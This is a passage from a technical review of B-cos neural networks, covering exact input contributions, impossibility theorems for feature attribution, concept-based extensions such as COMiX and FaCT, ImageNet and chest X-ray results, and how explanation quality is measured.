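Multiplying only the matrices of the layers above layer l splits the final output among the neurons of layer l. In the example, the first hidden unit contributes 0.399 × 4.608 = 1.840 to the output and the second contributes 0.533 × 0.392 = 0.209. Combining this split with the product of the matrices up to layer l shows which hidden neurons produced a score and which parts of the input activated them.

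Böhle and colleagues applied this to a B-cos DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. For some of its most active neurons, they found the images that activated each one most strongly and drew that neuron's row of W(x). Neurons in layer 38 responded to simple shapes such as curves, and some in layer 120 to whole objects such as streetcars. In layer 87, neuron 739 responded to wheels, neuron 797 to faces and neuron 938 to eyes, across different colours, sizes and poses. They checked the first 100 images for each of these neurons by hand and found that the explanations reliably highlighted the concept. This supports the labels for strong activations, but it is weaker evidence of what the neurons do when they are only weakly active, as any one neuron is for most images.

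Several other neurons responded to watermarks. A watermark is unrelated to what a photograph shows, but it can help a classifier if watermarks are more common in some classes than others. Böhle and colleagues collected the 500 images that most strongly activated neuron 341 and found text in or over the images throughout the set. These images were spread very unevenly across classes, though some unevenness is inevitable because 500 images can't cover 1,000 classes. So the watermark is informative, and the network has a detector for it. Showing that the detector changes decisions would also require measuring its contribution to the class scores.

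In the 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues used the product of the layers above a given layer to find patterns of activity in that layer that contributed strongly to the output, rather than picking out active neurons. Each pattern is a direction in the layer's activity and can involve many neurons at once. In layer 87 of a DenseNet-121, these included patterns for bicycle wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear.

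### Subtracting two maps

Each class score is a sum over the same pixels, so the difference between two scores is also a sum over those pixels. Subtracting one class's contribution map from another's shows which class each pixel supports more, and by how much. The fixed offset in the loss cancels, so the difference map sums to the full difference between the two logits.

Suppose the network in the example had a second class, whose unit in the last layer has the weights (0.6, −0.8). Its output would be 1.299, with contributions of 0.353 and 0.946. Subtracting these from the first class's contributions, 1.397 and 0.652, leaves about 1.04 for the first input and −0.29 for the second. The first class's output is higher by 0.75, but the second input contributes more to the second class. Neither class's contributions show this on their own, since all four are positive.

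Böhle and colleagues drew such maps for ImageNet pictures on which the DenseNet-121's predictions were uncertain, using orange where the evidence favoured the most likely class and blue where it favoured the second most likely. Different parts of each picture supported different classes, which gives a concrete reason for the uncertainty. They show only a few selected images, so it is unclear how often the evidence separates this clearly. A difference map would be nearly blank if the same pixels supported both classes equally, as they might for two similar breeds of dog. The separate maps for each class are then more useful, because they still show which pixels the network relied on.

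## What an exact contribution tells and what it leaves open

Böhle and colleagues claim that W(x) "faithfully summarises the full model computations". This is true of the output, since multiplying W(x) by x reproduces it exactly. But W(x) is specific to a single input and doesn't show how the cosines depend on that input. For example, the B-cos unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 outputs 4.608 for (4, 3). A linear unit with fixed weights (0.576, 0.768) gives the same output and the same contributions for this input. At (4, 0), the linear unit outputs 2.304 and the B-cos unit outputs 1.44. A reader who sees only the contributions at (4, 3) can't tell which of the two units produced them.

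### Other exact sums

Exactness requires only that the products of the weights and inputs add up to the output. For the input (4, 3), adding any multiple of (3, −4) to the weights leaves this sum unchanged, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The two contributions could therefore be any pair of numbers that sum to 4.608. The table shows four such pairs.

| Decomposition | Weights | First input | Second input |
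|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | (0.576, 0.768) | 2.304 | 2.304 |
| Input×Gradient | (0.415, 0.983) | 1.659 | 2.949 |
| Shapley values, with 0 for an absent input | (0.516, 0.848) | 2.064 | 2.544 |
| Rescaled copy of the input | (0.737, 0.553) | 2.949 | 1.659 |

Input×Gradient is exact here by Euler's theorem because, as in the two-layer example, doubling the input doubles the output. It differs from the B-cos row because the derivative also takes account of the changing cosine:

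Input×Gradient contribution of xᵢ = B × (B-cos contribution of xᵢ) − (B − 1) × output × xᵢ² / ‖x‖²

For the first input, this gives 2 × 2.304 − 4.608 × 16/25 = 1.659. Because ŵ gives more weight to the second input, increasing the first input turns x away from ŵ, so the derivative assigns the first input less credit. At B = 1 the last term is zero and the two methods agree.

The Euler identity doesn't hold for every architecture. If a normalisation layer divides a signal by its spread, doubling the signal leaves the output unchanged, and the inputs times their derivatives sum to zero. Softmax attention also breaks the identity, because doubling the inputs changes the attention weights. B-cos contributions remain exact in both cases if the calculation holds the divisors and attention weights constant.

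The last row of the table uses the weights f(x) x / ‖x‖², which are the input multiplied by a number. With these weights, the contributions sum exactly to the output of any network, trained or untrained. For an image, the weights would look exactly like the image and contain no information about the network except its score. A map can therefore have an exact sum and closely resemble the input without being a good explanation.

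The argument for W(x) therefore has to rest on where its numbers come from and on weight-input alignment. Each factor in W(x) is either a weight vector that the network stores or a number that it computes while processing the input, so W(x) is the weighting that the network applied. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks allow the same rewriting, but say that the weights of ReLU networks at a given input don't generally have a comparable interpretation in terms of alignment.

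This reply rules out the copied input, whose weights don't depend on the network's own weights, but not Input×Gradient, which uses the same stored weights and cosines as B-cos contributions. B-cos contributions describe how the network weighted the input it received, while Input×Gradient also accounts for how that weighting would change if the input changed. Experiments are needed to determine which is more informative for a trained network.

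### Contribution and removal

An input's contribution can differ from the amount by which the output would fall without that input. In the example, both inputs contribute 2.304, but setting the first to 0 lowers the output by 2.688, and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 3.168.

The difference arises because removing one input changes the weight of the other. Without the second input, the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.6, so the first input's weight falls from 0.576 to 0.36 and its contribution from 2.304 to 1.44. The output therefore loses the second input's contribution of 2.304 and 0.864 of the first input's contribution. The two removal effects add up to 5.856, more than the whole output, because each includes some of the benefit of having both inputs.

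Removing an input with a positive contribution can even raise the output. In the two-layer network of the previous section, the second input contributes 0.652 to an output of 2.049, but setting it to 0 raises the output to 2.887. This is because the remaining input, (4, 0), activates the second hidden unit much more strongly, and the last layer gives that unit the larger weight. Increasing the second input slightly, from 3 to 3.1, also lowers the output to 2.046.

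An input can also affect the output without contributing to it. A B-cos unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2 gives its second input a weight of zero, so that input's contribution is always zero. The unit outputs 3.2 for (4, 3) but only 0.53 for (4, 30), because the larger second input turns the input vector away from the weight vector. In both cases, the first input's contribution equals the whole output. In attention layers, inputs likewise affect the output by changing the attention weights, and the contributions don't include this effect.

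Finally, an input with a large contribution may be replaceable. Suppose a MaxOut pair has one unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and another with ŵ = (0, 1). For (4, 3), the pair outputs the first unit's value, 3.2, all of which comes from the first input. If the first input is set to 0, the pair outputs the second unit's value, 3, so the output falls by only 0.2. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the same problem in images: a bicycle remains recognisable if any one pixel is removed, but not if all the pixels of a wheel are removed. They conclude that the importance of a part can't be deduced from the importance of its individual pixels.

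Removal is not a more correct measure than contribution, because the experimenter has to replace the removed pixel with something, and the result depends on the replacement. In the six-channel encoding, black is a colour like any other, and six zeros don't correspond to any colour. Srinivas and Fleuret found that blacking out the pixels that several attribution methods ranked most important in ImageNet photographs changed a VGG-16's output about as much as blacking out random pixels. They attribute this to the artificial edges that the black pixels create, which interfere with the network's classification. They therefore preferred to remove the least important pixels and check that the output barely changed.

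### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map of input scores can in general satisfy two reasonable requirements, completeness and weak dependence. Completeness, which they define more loosely than an exact sum, requires that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Weak dependence applies to piecewise-linear networks and requires the map to stay the same throughout each linear region, where the network applies one fixed set of weights and biases. The proof depends on the bias, which, as the first section explained, has no entry in such a map.

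Their proof makes an exception for piecewise-linear networks without biases. A B-cos network with B = 1 and MaxOut is one of these, and its W(x) meets both requirements. With B above 1, the network has no linear regions in general, so weak dependence doesn't constrain it. The theorem therefore doesn't count against B-cos explanations, but the conflict behind it remains. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that people call a feature important either when changing it would greatly affect the output or when it accounts for a large part of the output. In a bias-free ReLU network, the same weights describe both kinds of importance. Raising B above 1 strengthens alignment but makes W(x) differ from the derivative.

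Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about the effect of changing a feature. They imagine a user who has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that raising a loan applicant's income raises the model's score or that it lowers it. The user sees only the attribution. The theorem concerns methods with two properties:

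- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any method with these two properties, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model that combines any chosen attribution for a feature with any chosen behaviour as that feature varies near the input. In the worst case, a user can't predict that behaviour from the attribution any better than by guessing.

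B-cos contributions do not fit these premises well. They sum to the output, and a zero input gives a zero output, so they satisfy completeness for an all-zero baseline, but the definition requires it for every baseline. Their construction doesn't guarantee linearity either. The theorem also assumes that the class includes models whose output, near the current input, follows any chosen curve as one feature changes and ignores all other features. Plain bias-free B-cos networks can't follow every such curve, because doubling their input must double their output. If the output depended on only one feature over some range, it would therefore have to be a fixed multiple of that feature.

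The six-channel encoding weakens this last defence for images. The six numbers at each pixel always sum to 3, so a doubled image is not a valid input, and the scaling rule does not directly limit how the network treats real photographs. The encoding also allows something close to a bias. At B = 2, a unit that looks at one pixel and has equal weights for all six channels outputs between 0.87 and 1.22 whatever the colour. The B-cos map attributes this nearly constant signal to the pixel, whereas the same signal from an ordinary bias would not be attributed to any input.

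So the theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to B-cos contributions, but two of the inferences Bilodeau and colleagues warn against still fail for them. A positive attribution need not mean that increasing the feature increases the output, as the two-layer network shows. A zero attribution need not mean that the feature has no effect, as the unit with ŵ = (1, 0) shows. Bilodeau and colleagues blame these failures partly on baselines far from the input, which B-cos contributions don't use. They also blame completeness, because requiring the scores to sum to a particular total has little to do with how the output changes when a feature changes.

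Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient does better on one narrow task, since it can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. It gives no such guarantee for larger changes. They also tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects of changing a feature about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME were sometimes better on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. They recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. This is as easy with a B-cos network as with any other, but the single forward and backward pass that produces a B-cos explanation cannot replace those runs.

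Other theorems concern correlated features, which are common in photographs and text. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result of Bilodeau and colleagues depends on complicated models, and proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scores for groups of features can succeed in these cases. This supports reading a B-cos map by region rather than by pixel, although adding up the contributions in a region still doesn't give the effect of removing that region.

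*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here describes a ranking, not a sum.) The proof relies on there being many different models that perform equally well. A B-cos map describes one trained network, so it can be exact for that network and still differ from the map of another, equally accurate one. This is acceptable for a reader who wants to learn about the network, but it is a more serious problem for one who wants to learn which features matter in the world.

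### Manipulated explanations

A model's owner may want its explanations to look innocent. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that further training can drastically change a network's explanations with little loss of accuracy. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) presented a manipulation that makes a model reproduce arbitrary target explanations without changing its class probabilities on any of the data. An experiment in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a term to the training loss that pushed the gradients towards a meaningless patch in the top left corner of every image. Accuracy stayed the same, but maps from two other popular methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, also became uninterpretable.

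These attacks work by changing a model's derivatives without changing its answers on real data. W(x) is not the derivative of a B-cos network, so an attack that works on gradients may not work on W(x). There seems to be no published attack on B-cos maps, but this may only mean that few people have tried.

Alignment pressure should make some manipulations harder. If two features are always equal, the owner of a linear model can shift credit from one to the other without changing the output. In a B-cos unit, the same shift turns the weights away from the input and lowers the output, as with the weights (101, −99) in the earlier example. A network might compensate with more units, and nobody appears to have measured how much protection remains in practice.

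The unit with ŵ = (1, 0) lets its second input suppress the output while that input's contribution stays at zero. A model could also, in principle, use a sensitive attribute in this way without working against alignment, and its contributions would still add up exactly. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the dependence, but an auditor could detect it by changing the attribute and running the model again.

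### From regions to concepts

Even a faithful map shows only where the evidence is. If a B-cos network's map highlights a dog's head, it doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the presence of eyes. Two extensions, each co-authored by one of the inventors of B-cos networks, try to supply this information.

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, explain a classification by pointing to similar parts of training images. They start with a trained B-cos network and use the features in its last layer before the class scores. For each class, they select the features that carry the most information about whether an image belongs to it. COMiX then classifies a new image as follows:

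1. Find the training image with the most similar features overall, and take its class as a provisional label.
2. Take the selected features for that class.
3. For each of these features, find the training images with the closest values.
4. Choose the final class by a majority vote among the labels of those images.

The rows of W(x) show which part of the new image and which part of each training image produced a feature. In one example, COMiX correctly identified a Bombay cat using seven training images of Bombay cats and one of a boxer dog. Step 3 compares only one number per feature, and two different regions can produce the same number. The explanation therefore shows exactly where each number came from, but the viewer has to judge whether the regions resemble each other, as the explanation is meant to suggest. The provisional label also matters because it determines which features are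 included in the vote.

COMiX loses some accuracy. With a vision transformer, it reached 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos network and 78.9% for a conventional one. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, it reached 74.1%, compared with 79.2% for the B-cos network, but it was slightly more accurate than the B-cos network on photographs of cars.

COMiX's explanations had mixed results in tests. When Sivaprasad and colleagues added pixels in order of importance, COMiX scored 0.737 and the best competing method scored 0.495 (higher is better). When they deleted pixels instead, COMiX scored 0.121, worse than the best competitor's 0.110 (lower is better). They copied the competitors' scores from an earlier paper, so differences between the underlying models may account for part of both gaps.

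*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact sum but changes what is summed. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network without changing the network's weights. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, called concepts, using only a few at a time. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and in most versions at most 32 can be active at each position in the image. The rest of the B-cos network receives only the rebuilt activity. Because the autoencoder has no biases, every class score is exactly a sum of concept contributions, and every concept's activation is exactly a sum of pixel contributions.

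In one case, the network mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball. The concept contributions showed that balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs had supported both classes. The ordinary B-cos maps for the two classes hadn't made this reason clear. A person or a separate labelling method still has to name the concepts. An automatic method suggested "flexible" for the concept that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe as limbs.

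The sum is exact for the modified network, which differs slightly from the original because the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The change lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and increased the time to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to 108–112 seconds.

To check whether a concept picks out the same thing in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the highlighted regions using DINOv2, a separately trained image model. Random regions score about zero, while the individual channels of a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.09 and the FaCT concepts scored 0.37. In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated the concepts as far more interpretable than B-cos channels. Adding maps of where each concept appeared in the image raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. However, the published comparison covers concepts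 that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and items selected for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again anyway.

FaCT also provides some evidence on how a concept's contribution relates to the effect of removing it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts one by one, starting with those that contributed most, and the class score fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, a measure based on many random deletions. So large contributions tended to identify concepts whose removal mattered, even though a concept's contribution does not equal the change in score when it is removed. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because the concept dictionary was so large that the researchers had to use far fewer random samples than usual, and even these required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

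In the earlier layers, deleting only a few concepts, all of them active in every image, made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the layer's average activity, which an autoencoder without biases has to store somewhere. When they excluded these concepts from deletion, the test still favoured the B-cos contributions. But a concept that is present in every image works much like a bias, and its share of the score is little help in identifying what distinguishes one image from another.

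The dictionary of concepts is not unique. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders with different limits on the number of active concepts, the dictionaries were similar but not identical, with stability scores of 0.76 for an earlier layer and 0.70 for a later one. Each dictionary gives an exact sum for its own modified network, so we can't use exactness to decide which dictionary best describes the original network.

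## Image classifiers trained from scratch: accuracy, localisation and cost

In the 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues rebuilt four standard convolutional image classifiers with B-cos units: VGG-11, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. VGG is a plain stack of layers, a ResNet adds each block's input to its output, a DenseNet passes each layer's output to the later layers of its block, and an Inception network runs filters of several sizes side by side. Adding and joining signals are linear operations, so the input contributions still sum exactly to the output in all four networks.

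Böhle and colleagues replaced every convolutional and fully connected layer with B-cos units in MaxOut pairs. They also removed the ReLUs, batch normalisation and max-pooling. This maintained the pressure on weights to align with their inputs and ensured that a single linear map could summarise the network.

As in the CIFAR-10 networks, signals weakened from layer to layer, so Böhle and colleagues multiplied each layer's output by s/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit and s is a constant for the architecture. They set s to 100 for the ResNet and the DenseNet, 200 for Inception and 1,000 for VGG. They also divided the final output by another constant, which ranged from 0.001 for the DenseNet to 10 for the ResNet. Using the B-cos unit therefore required some tuning by experiment for each architecture.

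They then trained all four networks from scratch on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with the same simple recipe. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the network's top-ranked class is correct.

| Architecture | Conventional (%) | B-cos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
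| Inception-v3 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

Training the B-cos DenseNet-121 for 200 epochs, with smaller batches and a smoother learning-rate schedule, raised its accuracy to 74.4% and closed the gap.

The comparison is not tightly controlled. The conventional networks were publicly available models with their own training recipes, and the B-cos networks had about twice as many weights because of MaxOut.

### The 2023 networks

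In their 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2024, Böhle and colleagues brought back normalisation without biases and dropped MaxOut from most networks. They also used the 1/C training targets described earlier. They trained most of the convolutional networks for 90 epochs with a recipe based on the one for the conventional models. One change was gradient clipping that adapts to the size of the weights, because B-cos networks had much smaller gradients than conventional ones.

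Böhle and colleagues also reversed the last two steps of a ResNet. Normally, the network averages its features over the whole image and then classifies the average. Their version scores each position and then averages the scores, which makes it easier to test the network on images larger than those it trained on. The order makes no difference in a conventional network, since both steps are linear, but it matters here because a B-cos classifier is non-linear.

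The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent. The paper reports the conventional results as differences from the B-cos results, and the last two columns show them converted back to accuracies.

| Architecture | B-cos | Conventional | Conventional, trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
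| ResNet-101 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 73.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 79.5 | 80.9 | – |
| ResNet-152, 600 epochs | 80.2 | 82.3 | – |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 77.5 | 82.5 | – |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 600 epochs | 79.7 | 84.1 | – |

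With the standard recipe, the B-cos networks are on average about 1.1 points less accurate than the conventional ones. Böhle and colleagues point out that this gap disappears when the conventional networks also have no biases. But the bias-free baselines look poorly trained, since the ResNet-101 reaches only 70.1%, less than the much smaller ResNet-34. Grabska-Barwińska gradually removed the biases from a trained ResNet-50 and kept more than 99% of its performance. Conventional networks with biases are also the better comparison for anyone deciding whether to use a B-cos network.

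The 600-epoch recipe adds heavier data augmentation, such as blending two training images or pasting part of one into another. It raised the accuracy of both B-cos ResNets by 3.6 points, but they remained 1.4 and 2.1 points behind their conventional versions. The gap was much larger for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned this recipe for conventional ConvNeXt models, and expect B-cos models to improve with similar effort. That may be true, but converting a model to B-cos can still lose several points of accuracy when its architecture and training recipe were developed together.

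### The grid pointing game

Both papers measure explanation quality with the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele had already used for their 2021 networks. It works as follows:

1. For each class, rank the images that the network classifies correctly by its confidence.
2. Choose nine classes at random and arrange the most confident unused image of each in a 3×3 mosaic. Repeat this until there are 500 mosaics.
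3. For each of the nine classes, compute an explanation of that class's logit over the whole mosaic.
4. Smooth the map by averaging over windows of 15×15 pixels. Each tile is 224 pixels wide, so this hardly blurs the borders between tiles.
5. Divide the positive contribution in the correct tile by the positive contribution in the whole mosaic.

A map that spreads its contributions evenly scores 1/9, or 11.1%. If the map for "owl" has a contribution of 6 in the owl's tile, 2 in a car's tile and −3 in a dog's tile, it scores 6/8, or 75%, because negative contributions don't count.

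Smoothing lets neighbouring contributions of opposite sign cancel. If two adjacent pixels in a wrong tile contribute 5 and −4, the unsmoothed map has a misplaced contribution of 5. Averaging the two pixels gives each 0.5, which reduces the misplaced total to 1. Noisy maps benefit most from this, so smoothing probably narrows the lead of B-cos explanations.

### Results against other explanation methods

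In 2022, Böhle and colleagues compared the B-cos maps with those from seven post-hoc methods. The plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients (with 50 steps) use gradients directly. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. LIME and RISE run the network on altered copies of each image, 500 in this comparison. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

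The B-cos maps scored close to the maximum on all four architectures and beat every post-hoc method applied to the same networks. No post-hoc method explained a conventional network as well as the B-cos maps explained its B-cos version. Grad-CAM and LIME often did well, but their scores varied widely. Grad-CAM also explains only the end of the network, one layer out of 121 in the DenseNet, so its maps are coarse.

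The 2023 paper leaves out RISE and adds Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass. The B-cos maps again scored highest. The table below compares them with Integrated Gradients. Its scores are percentages calculated from the published differences.

| Architecture | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, conventional network |
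|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.3 | 57.7 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | 91.8 | 42.5 | 24.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 86.2 | 45.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-152, 600 epochs | 85.3 | 41.1 | 29.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 600 epochs | 81.4 | 46.2 | 26.8 |

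In the table, switching from a standard to a B-cos ResNet-50 while keeping Integrated Gradients raises the score from 26.9% to 57.5%. Replacing Integrated Gradients with the B-cos map then raises it to 90.2%. So roughly half of the gain comes from a network that is easier to explain even with a post-hoc method, and the rest comes from using W(x). Böhle and colleagues found that other post-hoc methods also worked better on B-cos networks, except Grad-CAM on the VGG network.

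On the same network, the B-cos maps also locate the object better than Input×Gradient maps. The two methods use the same stored weights and differ only in whether they hold the cosines constant, so the improvement comes from holding them constant, which is relevant to a question left open in the previous section. For the 2022 networks, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline is identical to Input×Gradient. Scaling the input of these networks doesn't change the gradient, so averaging the gradient along the path from zero gives the same gradient as at the input itself.

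The new training recipe made the networks more accurate but lowered their localisation scores, by 4 points for the ResNet-50 and 6 points for the ResNet-152. The recipe changed both the length of training and the augmentation, so the results don't show which was responsible.

Böhle and colleagues also scored maps that kept only the roughly 11,300 pixels with the largest contributions, about 2.5% of the mosaic. The scores rose further, so the strongest contributions were more reliably in the right tile than the weaker ones.

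### Weaknesses of the test

As Böhle and colleagues state, the game assumes that a network treats each tile much as it would treat the same picture on its own. This is reasonable for convolutional networks, whose filters each cover a small patch, but vision transformers need a modified test because their attention layers mix information from the whole mosaic.

The choice of images is also favourable, because the network classifies all of them correctly and with high confidence. The scores therefore provide little evidence about explanations of mistakes or doubtful cases, which are often the ones people most want explained.

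A more basic difficulty is that the network may also find evidence for a class outside the correct tile, which is only where the class appears. Boehle, the first author of the B-cos papers, writes in a doctoral thesis that we do not know for certain which input patterns a model uses. If a mosaic contains two similar breeds of dog, the network may find evidence for one breed in the picture of the other. A faithful map would show this and receive a lower score. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the metric can penalise faithful maps in this way.

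A map can also score 100% without being informative, because everything inside the correct tile counts as correct, including the background. Colouring the whole tile evenly gets this score, and so would a separate program that recognised the nine pictures without using the network being explained. If a network recognised a tench by the fingers holding it, as the BagNets did, a map that highlighted the fish would score as well as one that highlighted the fingers.

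Boehle's thesis proposes a test in which the researcher ensures that the model cannot use certain regions of the input. Any credit given to those regions is then provably wrong. B-cos maps should pass this test automatically, because W(x) contains only zeros for an input that has no path to the output. Input×Gradient should also pass automatically, so the test can identify unfaithful methods but cannot show which of these two is better.

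The developers of B-cos networks also designed the localisation game, which matters mainly because B-cos training favours high scores on it. The 1/C targets encourage a network to output zero for absent classes, which discourages positive evidence for "owl" in the other eight tiles. Softmax training does not discourage such evidence if it is equal for all classes, because it then cancels out of the probabilities. A conventional network can therefore lose points for positive contributions that do not affect its predictions. Comparing explanation methods on the same B-cos network avoids this problem, and the B-cos explanations still lead Integrated Gradients by about 26 to 49 points on the networks with standard training.

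Neither paper includes another numerical test of the explanations, such as measuring how much the class score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. The results are good evidence that B-cos maps locate the recognised object, but weaker evidence about which details of the object the decision depended on.

### Computing cost

In 2022, Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than conventional networks of the same size, because they also have to normalise the weights and compute the cosine factors. A layer can compute the length of each input patch once for all its units, so these steps add little arithmetic compared with the convolution. Much of the delay probably comes from writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. This fits with their expectation that optimised code would reduce the overhead substantially, but the 2023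 paper gives no new figure.

The 60% figure applies to networks of equal size, so it leaves out the computation added by MaxOut's additional weights. The 2023 networks mostly avoid that extra computation. B-cos explanations also take less computation than those of Integrated Gradients, which took 50 gradient computations per map in these experiments. Someone who needs predictions for millions of images but explanations for only a few would still use more computation overall with a B-cos network.

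### Grid artefacts and chest X-rays

The grid patterns in the explanations of B-cos ResNets matter more in chest X-rays than in everyday photographs, because they could mislead a doctor looking for a faint shadow on a lung. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2025) traces the patterns to strided convolutions, which lower the resolution of an image by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time. Fine detail that the coarser grid can't represent then turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing.

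A stride can leave a grid in the map. Along one row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every other pixel twice and the pixels in between only once. The network therefore has more ways to use some pixels than others, and this unevenness appears in W(x). Because the grid comes from the computation itself, removing it faithfully requires changing the network. If the map were edited instead, its contributions would no longer add up exactly to the network's output.

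Kleinmann and colleagues move the filter one pixel at a time and lower the resolution in a separate step. They tried two methods for that step:

- BlurPool blurs the signal slightly before it discards positions.
- FLCPooling converts the signal into frequencies and removes those that are too high for the coarser grid.

Both operations are linear and add no bias, so the contributions should still sum exactly to the output. Computation increases because a filter that used to move two pixels at a time now processes about four times as many positions.

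Kleinmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on two sets of X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around the abnormal regions. The RSNA set has 26,684 images labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia. VinBigData has 15,000 images labelled for 14 conditions, several of which can occur in one patient. They started with models already trained on ImageNet and trained them all further on the X-rays.

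The standard B-cos network was almost as good at diagnosis as the conventional one. On RSNA with light data augmentation, it reached 83.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 63.2%, compared with 84.2% and 64.3% for the conventional network. A model that always predicted no pneumonia would already be about 77% accurate, because the published precision and recall imply that about 23% of the images show pneumonia. On VinBigData, the F1 scores were 43.7% for the B-cos network and 43.9% for the conventional one. Kleinmann and colleagues say that the anti-aliased versions perform at the same level.

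Each explanation's score is the share of its positive contribution that fell inside the experts' boxes. This resembles the grid pointing game, but uses real images and a much smaller target. The conventional network's explanations came from LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM. The table gives the scores in per cent. "Balanced" means that training used augmentation and also repeated images from under-represented classes.

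| Network and explanation | RSNA, plain training | RSNA, balanced | VinBigData, plain training | VinBigData, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, LayerCAM | 23.8 | 26.2 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Standard B-cos | 11.2 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 30.6 |
| B-cos with FLCPooling | 28.3 | 21.1 | 29.0 | – |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 21.5 | 25.8 | – | 29.7 |

On RSNA with plain training, the standard B-cos map was practically useless for finding pneumonia. It scored 11.2%, about the same as a map with evenly spread contributions would, because the boxes cover 11.65% of the image area. Both anti-aliasing methods, BlurPool and FLCPooling, helped a great deal. But only FLCPooling with plain training beat LayerCAM on this dataset, even though Kleinmann and colleagues write that FLCPooling achieves the highest scores in every setup. With balanced training, LayerCAM on the conventional network scored slightly higher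 than BlurPool and about 5 points higher than FLCPooling.

On VinBigData, the standard B-cos network beat LayerCAM without anti-aliasing. Adding anti-aliasing made little difference, and BlurPool lowered the score by about a point. Kleinmann and colleagues suggest that the tighter framing of the lungs in these images makes the disease easier to find. The standard network's maps scored well even though they still had visible grids.

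On RSNA, more than half of the strongest contributions fell inside the boxes, but the complete maps often highlighted wider areas of the chest. The network may use the surrounding tissue as context, or it may rely on something other than the disease, and comparing the maps with the boxes can't show which.

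## Fitting attention, normalisation and position into the linear map

A transformer processes a list of vectors called tokens. Each token represents a word or part of a word in a language model, and an image patch in a vision transformer (ViT). Each transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block updates each token with information from the others. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token separately, using two linear maps with an activation function between them. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, and a normalisation step usually rescales the tokens before each block. Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so the model also needs information about each token's position.

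For a given input, the network reduces to a single linear map only if attention, normalisation and position encoding each multiply their input by a matrix and add nothing.

### Attention

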